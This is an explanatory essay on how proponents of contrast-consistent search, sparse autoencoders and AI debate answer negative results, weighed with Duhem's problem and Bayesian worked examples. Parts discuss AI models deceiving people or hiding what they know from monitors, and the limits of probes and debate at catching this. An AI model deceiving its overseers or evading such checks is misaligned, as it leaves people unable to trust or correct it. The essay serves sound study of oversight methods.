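# How proponents of alignment methods answer damaging negative results

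## Three alignment methods and what each was meant to do

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including when people cannot easily check what a system has done. A negative result is a proof or an experiment that counts against a claim made for an alignment method. It rarely ends the discussion, because the method's proponents, who may or may not have invented it, usually reply. Their reply may fairly correct a bad test, or it may be a way to avoid ever giving up the method. To tell which, readers need to know something about how the method works and what its inventors wanted it to do.

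Disputes of this sort have run for years over contrast-consistent search, sparse autoencoders, and debate before a human judge. Contrast-consistent search and debate start from a worry about human feedback. Developers tune language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training produces models that sound truthful without necessarily being so. Sparse autoencoders start from a different problem, which is that people cannot read the internal steps by which neural networks reach their outputs.

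### Activations, probes and baselines

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) examined Pythia-70M, a small model whose main list at each layer has 512 entries per token. One can picture such a list as a point in a 512-dimensional space. There is a fair amount of evidence that some concepts correspond to directions in such spaces. The best-known example comes from older word models, where subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near "queen".

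A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a language model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects the activations for, say, a thousand statements she already knows to be true or false, and fits one weight for each entry in the activations. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

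An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, a simpler method that the new one has to beat. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and reported an average accuracy of 71.2% on yes-no tasks, where coin-flipping would score 50%. The models' own answers, corrected for any general lean towards one answer, scored 67.2%. A linear probe with access to the labels scored 83.7%, which the paper treats as a ceiling. Contrast-consistent search therefore made a modest gain of 4 percentage points over the models' own answers and fell 12.5 points short of the ceiling. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) also used a floor, a probe with random weights that has learned nothing from the data.

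Unlike most tests, an out-of-distribution test draws its questions from a different source than the training data. For example, a researcher might fit a probe on film reviews and then test it on geography questions. Alignment researchers care about such tests because they often want to use a method on questions that people can't label. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Burns argued that human feedback is more or less sufficient for a human-level model, so the hard part is finding a method that generalises to settings nobody can supervise.

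### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) replaces labels with the logical fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The procedure starts from a set of yes-no questions and completes each one twice. Farquhar and colleagues give the example "Are cats mammals?", which yields "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). These two texts are a contrast pair. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations for each.

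These activations differ in a useless way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that relied on the last word alone would meet every logical requirement and would answer "Yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore add a normalisation step. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations.

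In an invented example with one number per text, "Are cats mammals?" gives 5.5 with "Yes" and 0.5 with "No", while "Are cats reptiles?" gives 4.5 with "Yes" and 1.5 with "No". The "Yes" average is 5 and the "No" average is 1. Subtracting each average from its own group leaves the mammal question with +0.5 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "No", and the reptile question with −0.5 for "Yes" and +0.5 for "No". This removes the large gap between "Yes" and "No" texts, and the remaining values are positive for true texts and negative for false ones. In real activations, something other than truth may stand out most once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) calls the expectation that it will be truth an implicit assumption of the method.

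Next comes a linear probe, p, which turns each normalised activation into a probability. With no labels to fit, its weights have to come from some other target. CCS uses a loss (a score that training pushes down) with two terms for each pair:

- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is 0 when at least one of them is 0. For example, if a half-trained probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the consistency term is [0.9 − 0.8]² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss for this pair is 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The losses for other outputs on the same pair are as follows.

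| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The loss adds a consistency term and a confidence term because a probe could perfectly satisfy the first alone by giving 0.5 to everything, and the second alone by giving 0 to everything.

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the half-trained probe that is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5 and counts as "Yes". Swapping the probe's outputs gives 0.15, or "No", with the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored higher, and in an appendix they described a way to choose between the two without labels, using conjunctions. The formula also doesn't mention truth.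 Its connection to truth depends on the hope that few other features in a model behave this consistently under negation, which Farquhar and colleagues later challenged with a proof.

CCS was meant to find out what a model represents as true without relying on human labels or the model's own output. In principle, people could then use it on questions whose answers no human knows.

### Sparse autoencoders

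CCS searches for one direction, and its designers decide in advance what that direction should mean. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers search for thousands of directions at once and then work out what each one means, if anything.

A single neuron, which is one entry in a list of a model's activations, is a poor place to look for the model's concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

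An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small, separate network, which researchers train on the recorded activations of a language model. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard version is:

- encoder: f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
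- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

Here x is the activation. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, f(x), and the ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions. Each direction is a column of the matrix W_dec, and its weight is the matching entry of f(x). The two b terms are constant offsets. The loss is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the entries of f(x) times a number λ that the researcher chooses. The directions must keep a length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions to compensate.

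A toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct the activation exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single direction. It also favours a coefficient slightly below 5, because 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) has a total loss of only 0.4975, even with its small reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and they designed a variant of the SAE to eliminate it.

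Each item in the dictionary is a latent. It has an encoder part, which detects something in the activation, and a decoder part, which adds the corresponding direction back in. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as a learned feature of the SAE "rather than a feature of the data". This distinction is useful because many papers use "feature" for both. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept that the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode such a concept.

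Latents don't come with labels, so researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to say what those texts have in common, or have a language model do this. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model writes a description of the latent from sample texts, then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. One latent, described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description had no predictive value.

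A latent can work well even when its description is poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that picks out Italian subjects almost perfectly (0.989 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), despite its misleading automatic label, "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into a dictionary of 4,096 latents. With a good decomposition, they wrote, people could monitor a network for a particular concept, change its behaviour predictably by turning a latent up or down, and demonstrate that it was using a given property of the input to produce its output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible logbook, made by connecting an SAE to a working model and recording which concepts are active at each token. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that seeing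 a model's internals might reduce the risk of AI systems deceiving people in pursuit of undesirable goals.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to break a model's activations down into readable concepts, so that people could see which ones the model was using and intervene where necessary. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes them as a common tool for interpreting language models.

### Debate and consultancy

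In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Debate requires no access to activations. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train the debaters by having them play against each other many times. After training, users could skip the debate and take the opening answer.

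In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, but Bob takes the lead by proposing Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow only the line of argument that each thinks most damaging to the other, so the judge never hears everything there is to say about the two places. They stop when neither expects a further statement to change the judge's mind.

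All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their example is a photograph of a cat that only the debaters can see. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that there would then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle as well. Each lie needs another to support it, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. The paper backs the claim with an analogy from complexity theory and a small automated experiment in which a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them and the dishonest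 player had to commit to a false answer in advance.

Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds for people and language is an empirical question. Their reasons to worry include that human judges may believe whatever they want to hear and may not understand the debates. Testing the claim requires debaters who know more than the judge. Michael and colleagues arranged this by having debaters, all of them human in the main experiment, read a short science-fiction story that the judge had not read. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The experimenters also assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, unlike in the original proposal, where both debaters may defend the same answer and nobody has to lie.

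Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison condition for debate experiments. The judge talks to a single consultant, who argues for one answer, and a coin flip decides whether that answer is the right one. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate. Consultancy was meant to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of an unreliable expert with no opponent to point out the flaws. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.

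How much such a gap proves depends on what one takes consultancy to represent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think it is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They added a condition in which the judge answers alone, and they regard a clear win over that condition as much better evidence for debate. They also tried "open" consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a "double" consultancy, in which the judge reads separate cases for both answers. This differs from debate only in lacking rebuttals, so any remaining advantage for debate has to come from them. Consultancy also occurs outside the laboratory. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation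 as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person who questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer is already in a consultancy.

Debate was meant to let people give accurate feedback to systems that know more than they do, by having an equally capable opponent point out each system's errors.

### Five kinds of reply

When a result goes against one of these methods, its proponents tend to do one of five things.

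- They narrow the claim, replacing the one that the result refutes with a weaker one that it does not touch.
- They dispute the measurement, on the ground that the experiment scored something other than what the method was for.
- They call the test artificial, because the failure depends on conditions that they do not expect in real use.
- They promise that scale or a better version will work, as Michael and colleagues did when debate showed no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 in the experts' roles: the model, they suggested, might not yet argue or deceive well enough.
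- They give the method a new purpose, as *Position* (2025) does in recommending SAEs for the discovery of unknowns.

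## How much a failed test should count before any reply is heard

Proponents who dispute a measurement, call a test artificial or promise a better version all blame a failure on something other than the method. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why they can always do this. A physicist can derive a prediction from a hypothesis only by combining it with auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about how the instruments work and what their readings mean. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

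One of his examples concerns polarised light. F. E. Neumann held that its vibrations run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that a certain arrangement of beams should then produce light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with the result if brightness depends on their average potential energy instead.

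Michael and colleagues made the same kind of logically permissible move when they suggested that GPT-4's weakness as a debater, rather than debate itself, might explain their negative result.

Such explanations need not be equally good, and there may not always be one. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never committed himself to the view that any hypothesis can be saved by adjusting other assumptions. Duhem left the decision about whether to keep a hypothesis to "good sense". The physicist Biot had long defended the theory that light consists of particles, but he gave it up after Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Biot could have kept defending the theory without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that doing so would have gone against good sense. Duhem admitted, though, that both camps usually claim to have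 good sense, and he warned that vanity makes people lenient towards their own system and severe towards other people's. Lakatos and Meehl later proposed ways to judge a long series of defences, but a rough calculation is possible even after a single failure.

### Dorling's calculation

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to divide the blame for a failed prediction. To apply the theorem, one lists the possibilities, multiplies the starting probability of each by the probability of the observed result if that possibility were true, and divides each product by the sum of all the products.

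Dorling's case comes from nineteenth-century astronomy. Newton's theory gave the wrong figure for a slow apparent speeding-up of the Moon. The prediction also relied on an assumption that tidal friction was too small to matter. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out the arithmetic. Dorling gave the theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, and treated them as independent. They cannot both be true, since together they contradict the observation. He also judged the observation 50 times as likely if the assumption was false as it would be if the assumption was true and Newton was wrong. The remaining possibilities then have these weights:

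- Newton right, assumption false: 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 = 18
- Newton wrong, assumption false: 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 2
- Newton wrong, assumption true: 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06

The probability that Newton's theory is right is now 18/20.06, or 0.897, so the failed test barely lowered it. The probability that the assumption is right fell from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that this result depends less on the high starting probability of Newton's theory than it seems to. If the theory starts at a probability of 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the failed test lowers the theory only to 0.56, but lowers the assumption to 0.067. Newton's theory was protected because no rival did any better. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of the probability astronomers gave to rival theories belonged to theories that would produce an effect of this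 kind. He contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Nearly every rival theory predicted that they would rise, so Marx's theory became much less probable when they did.

Alignment methods are in a position closer to that of Marx's theory than Newton's. If a method does not work, a failed test is unsurprising. A proponent who blames an assumption may be right, but the failure should still lower confidence in the method more than the Moon's motion lowered confidence in Newton's theory.

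### One failed test

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any alignment method. A proponent thinks a method works with probability 0.9, and a doubter says 0.6. Both think the test is sound with probability 0.8, whether or not the method works. The method would fail a sound test with probability 0.1 if it works and 0.9 if it does not. It would fail an unsound test with probability 0.7 either way, because bad data or weak debaters would spoil the results of good and bad methods alike.

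The method fails. Each entry below multiplies the starting probability of a possibility by the chance of failure under it.

| Possibility | Proponent | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Method works, test sound | 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048 |
| Method works, test unsound | 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.126 | 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.084 |
| Method does not work, test sound | 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.288 |
| Method does not work, test unsound | 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 | 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
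| Total | 0.284 | 0.476 |

For the proponent, the two rows in which the method works add up to 0.198. Dividing that by the total for all rows, 0.284, gives a probability of 0.70 that the method works, given the failed test. The same calculation gives 0.28 for the doubter. The result also lowers both people's trust in the test, from 0.8 to 0.51 for the proponent but only to 0.71 for the doubter.

One of them now thinks the method probably works and the test may well have been faulty, while the other thinks the method probably doesn't work and the test was probably fine. Neither has cheated, since they saw the same result, applied the same rule and disagreed only about how likely the method was to work before the test. Gershman (2018) argues more generally in *How to never be wrong* that people who keep a belief after contrary evidence may be reasoning correctly, although psychologists often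 attribute such persistence to mental shortcuts or wishful thinking.

The doubter loses some trust in the test even though the result supported the doubter's view. The doubter expected a sound test to produce a failure 42% of the time and an unsound one 70% of the time, so a failure is some evidence that the test is unsound. Dorling found the same pattern when he reconstructed an experiment by a physicist named Holt, who was testing quantum theory and, Dorling supposes, hoped to refute it. Holt got the result he wanted, but on Dorling's numbers his trust in his own apparatus should still have dropped from 0.8 to 0.69.

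The calculation is compatible with some defences of a method and rules out others. A proponent who accepts these inputs but still gives the method a probability of 0.9 after the failure has made a mistake. The more the proponent trusted the test beforehand, the further that probability should fall, to 0.82 if their trust was only 0.5 and to 0.57 if it was 0.95.

Mayo objects that none of this shows who is right. Anyone who swapped the inputs for Newton's theory and the tidal assumption would blame Newton's theory instead, and Bayes's theorem doesn't determine which inputs to use. She wants separate evidence about the assumption. When one telescope at the 1919 eclipse gave a result that disagreed with Einstein's prediction, Eddington, who believed Einstein, blamed a distorted mirror. According to Mayo, nobody cared how strongly he believed it, and the argument depended on an analysis of the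 data. In Dorling's less flattering account, there was no direct evidence of distortion at the time, only the thought that heat was more likely to distort the larger mirror.

Mayo also separates two replies that are easy to confuse. A proponent may say that nobody has ruled out a fault in the test, which is fair whenever an important assumption has gone unchecked. Saying that a fault in the test caused the failure is a much stronger claim and needs positive evidence of the fault.

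I find no conflict between her demand and Dorling's arithmetic, which shows how much a check is worth.

After the failure, the proponent's confidence in the method is 0.70. It drops to 0.5 if a check finds the test sound and returns to 0.9 if the check finds a fault in the test. The doubter's confidence would drop to 0.14 in the first case and return to 0.6 in the second. A reply that reports such a check therefore deserves far more weight than one that only names an assumption.

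### Several failed tests

If the method fails two more tests of the same quality, how much the proponent's confidence should fall depends on whether all three tests could be unsound for the same reason. If their possible flaws are unrelated, each failure multiplies the odds on the method by 0.22/0.86. If they share one possible flaw, the tests are either all sound or all unsound.

| Probability that the method works | Start | One failure | Two | Three |
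|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent, separate flaws | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Proponent, one shared flaw | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Doubter, separate flaws | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Doubter, one shared flaw | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

If the tests' possible flaws are separate, the proponent can save the method only by supposing that several unrelated things went wrong, which is hard to believe by the third failure. A shared flaw would explain every failure at once, so it would take about ten failures to bring the proponent's confidence in the method down to 0.15. If the flaw were so serious that an unsound test always failed, repeated failures would barely lower that confidence, from 0.73 after the first to 0.70 after the third.

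A critic who treats three failures with a common weak point as independent will therefore overstate the case, putting the probability that the proponent is right at 0.13 instead of 0.49. Checking the common assumption would be more useful than running a fourth test that also relies on it. If the assumption holds up, the probability falls from 0.49 to about 0.01.

The sequel to Holt's experiment illustrates this. As Dorling tells it, another physicist, Clauser, examined Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it and got the same result with it. Clauser then ran the experiment on his own set-up, which differed in minor details, and the result favoured quantum theory. In Dorling's reconstruction, the physicists initially gave the new set-up only an even chance of being adequate. Its preliminary result still raised their confidence in quantum theory to 0.89 and lowered their confidence in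 Holt's apparatus to about 0.07.

Independence also comes in degrees. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) discusses OPERA and ICARUS, two groups that could test whether neutrinos travel faster than light. They used different detectors but the same beam from CERN, so Claveau calls their independence partial. A fault in one detector would not affect the other group's result, but a fault in the beam could mislead both groups.

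Independent tests are not always preferable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) notes that the general thesis, that independent lines of evidence confirm more than repetitions do, is known to fail in some models. It would also fail in the example if an unsound test produced a failure only 10% of the time. Three failures would then leave the proponent's credence at 0.022 if the tests had separate flaws and at 0.015 if they shared one. Such flaws would be very unlikely to produce a run of failures, so the run would count as evidence that the tests were sound. Proponents rarely appeal to such flaws, however, because a flaw that seldom causes failures does little to explain one.

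When critics list several failures, readers should ask whether one false assumption could explain them all. Google DeepMind's researchers cited several SAE failures together, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the experiments had in common. Readers should ask the same question about a proponent's list of successes.

### What to settle before reading the reply

Replies often include a new account of what the method was for or what the test required, so it helps to settle four questions first, using only the original claim and the failed test.

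Before assigning a probability such as 0.9, a reader has to specify which of the proponents' claims it applies to. One claim is that CCS answers yes-no questions more accurately than the model's own output, and another is that CCS finds what the model represents as true. A proof that other features can also satisfy the CCS loss bears on the second claim but does not change the measured gain in accuracy.

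How much a failed test should count depends partly on what the test assumed. A debate experiment might assume that debaters argue competently and that judges read the transcript. The method itself may depend on some of the same assumptions. If judges in an experiment believe whatever they want to hear, as Irving and colleagues feared, a proponent can't dismiss this as a fault in the experiment, because debate would depend on human judges in real use too. A proponent could fault the experiment if judges skipped the transcript to finish early.

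How much a failed test should count depends partly on what result each side expected. The example gave a working method only a 10% chance of failing a sound test. If the test was so hard that a working method would fail it half the time, the proponent's confidence in the method should fall only from 0.9 to 0.85. Such estimates are unreliable once the result is out, and Mayo calls the attempt to imagine what scientists would have bet beforehand make-believe. A prediction written down before the experiment is much better evidence. On the original numbers, a pass would have raised the doubter's confidence from 0.6 to 0.89, so a critic who would have dismissed a pass is not entitled to treat the failure as strong evidence.

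A failed test should count for more when the baseline was weak. CCS scored below a linear probe that had access to the labels, which was expected because CCS is designed to work without them. Losing to a probe with random weights would be far more damaging. If consultancy is as weak a baseline as Kenton and colleagues think, debate's wins over it are weaker evidence for debate than they seem, and debate's failure to beat it with GPT-4 is harder to excuse.

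## Checking whether the original claim has been narrowed

Narrowing means replacing a refuted claim with a weaker one. Suppose a proponent says that CCS finds what a model knows, and a critic shows that it sometimes finds something else. The proponent might then say that CCS usually sorts right answers from wrong ones. This may well be true, and researchers ought to give up claims that fail. But a weaker claim is easier to defend, and it may no longer give anyone a reason to use the method.

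Readers can check a narrowed claim by asking three questions.

- Was the weaker claim on record before the negative result? If so, the proponent did not invent it to escape the result.
- Does the weaker claim still support the use that people wanted? A disclaimer can be old and honest and still leave the method without a purpose.
- Did the same person make the stronger claim? Supporters of a method often disagree about what it can do, and nobody has to answer for a colleague's optimism.

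### What Burns and colleagues claimed for CCS

Burns and colleagues put "discovering latent knowledge" and "without supervision" in the title of their December 2022 paper. In the abstract, they describe their results as an initial step toward discovering what language models know, "distinct from what they say".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" is more careful further down. It says that in practice CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy", and asks in what sense that direction has to do with truth. Part of its answer is that a probe trained on one kind of question often works on another. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The heading over this result is "CCS finds a task-agnostic representation of truth", but the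 text below it concludes only that models may have such a representation and that CCS may approximately find it.

The evidence that CCS finds something other than what models output comes partly from an experiment with misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most of the models were unaffected. The exception was UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered the model's accuracy because it was unfamiliar, not because it was misleading. The experiment shows that CCS can stay accurate when a model's answers get worse, but it is weaker evidence that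 the model internally represented the right answers while outputting different ones.

In the same month, Burns's companion post for alignment researchers gave a list of things that he did not think the paper showed:

- that future models will represent truth in a simple way when humans do not know the answer
- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense
- that anyone will be able to tell what a model believes from what a human would say
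- that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge
- that CCS can detect lying by a model that is actively deceptive
- that CCS is robust enough for real applications

In his view, the paper did show that one can classify answers as true or false from a model's activations with surprisingly high accuracy, without human labels, and sometimes when the model's output is unreliable.

The third disclaimer matters most. A model's output can differ from what a human would say, for instance when a strange prompt throws it off. A direction representing "what a human would say is true" could then outperform the model's output and produce the results in the paper. Burns also guessed that current models may represent only roughly what a human would say is true. If so, CCS in 2022 was recovering the model's representation of human opinion, which is much less than most readers would take "latent knowledge" to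 mean. A reviewer of the post observed in January 2024 that Burns discusses the danger of finding the wrong truth-like feature in the post, as a problem for future models, but not in the paper.

### The expectation that few features resemble truth

Burns thought the problem was solvable. He imagined a future model, GPT-n, with knowledge no human has, and expected it to represent only a few "truth-like" features. It might often be useful for such a model to compute whether a statement is true and whether a human would call it true, but it would rarely be useful to compute whether Bill Gates would call it true, unless the prompt required it.

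If there are only a few features, researchers could list them and pick the right one. Burns measured the remaining work in bits, each the answer to one yes-no question. He usually imagined one to three bits, enough to choose among at most eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. He also described a way to choose without labels, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should give close to 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer.

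The CCS paper depends on a similar expectation. According to Burns and colleagues, truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, the disclaimers do little damage to the plan, because CCS would still produce a short list that includes the right feature. Otherwise, CCS would produce one direction out of an unknown number, with no reason to trust that one. Critics were therefore right to attack the expectation, because refuting the claims Burns had already disclaimed would not have damaged his plan.

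### What the theorems prove

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published two theorems about the CCS loss in December 2023. The first begins with any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to every question. The rule need have nothing to do with the answers. It could, for example, assign 1 to questions that begin with "Are" and 0 to all others. Now take a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text, and put these values into the loss:

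- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because h is 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is 0

The probe's answer to the question is the average [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2, which equals h. So the loss is as low as it can be, and the probe just outputs the rule.

"Are cats reptiles?" begins with "Are". The probe gives 1 to "Are cats reptiles? Yes" and 0 to "Are cats reptiles? No", and concludes with full confidence and perfect consistency that cats are reptiles. A probe that answered every question correctly would get the same loss. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign ones and zeros, and all of them score zero. (A real probe can only approach 0 and 1, so its loss can only approach zero.)

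The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give any set of yes-no answers without changing its loss. The change replaces each of the probe's two outputs with one minus that output wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen answers. For instance, a probe that gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text answers "Yes". After the replacement, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer is "No". The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

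Farquhar and colleagues had to amend the confidence term to make this work, because the original term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. In the example, the original term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. The amended term uses the distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and stays at 0.01. Objecting to the amendment would not help a defender of CCS, because exchanging the two outputs also reverses the answer and leaves the original loss unchanged.

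The theorems show that every possible set of answers is compatible with a low CCS loss. This removes one reason for trusting CCS, which was that a probe with a low loss had probably found truth because little else would produce a low loss.

Farquhar and colleagues say that the theorems prove that such probes exist, "but not necessarily that they are actually learned" or that a linear probe can express them, so the theorems do not show that CCS gets things wrong in practice. A linear probe may be unable to follow the "Are" rule, for example, which gives a high score to a text that begins with "Are" and ends in "Yes", or begins with another word and ends in "No". The probe cannot do this by adding up separate evidence about the beginning and the end. It needs a direction in the activations that already combines them. Combining the answer to a question with the "Yes" or "No" that follows is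 useful to a language model, because the combination determines whether the text is true. Whether the model does the same with other properties of the question has to be tested.

Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless write that they "refute" the claim that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy the consistency structure. The theorems alone do not refute it, because they cover every conceivable rule, not specifically the features that models represent. The refutation also depends on their experiments, in which CCS often picked up features that they had planted in the text. A critic who cites only the theorems as proof that CCS does not find knowledge overclaims.

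Both sides still rely partly on intuition in the dispute over how many truth-like features a model has. Farquhar and colleagues reply to Burns that a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. That is plausible, but they did not count such features. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that they had no solid empirical evidence against Burns's expectation. When they looked for cases in which CCS picked up the mistaken beliefs of people with a particular political stance, they found mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They blamed the messiness of the experiment and still thought their hypothesis was probably right, with most of them putting the probability at 90–95%. Critics, like proponents, can keep a belief after a disappointing test by faulting the test, though to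 their credit these researchers reported the failure and said that it had lowered their confidence.

### Simpler methods and rival directions

Other critics asked whether the consistency loss explained CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method on the same contrast pairs. They subtracted the activations for each "No" text from those for the matching "Yes" text, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the direction along which data vary most. As Farquhar and colleagues report, Emmons pointed out in 2023 that this method was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. He concluded that the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning accounted for much of CCS's accuracy.

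The percentage makes the two methods look slightly closer than they are. In one version of their results, Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.1% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS. PCA therefore improved on the models' own answers by 2.9 points, a little under three quarters of CCS's 4-point gain. Still, the 1.1-point difference between the methods is small compared with the variation between prompts, which had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points for both. On RoBERTa, one of the six models, PCA did better than CCS by 3.6 points.

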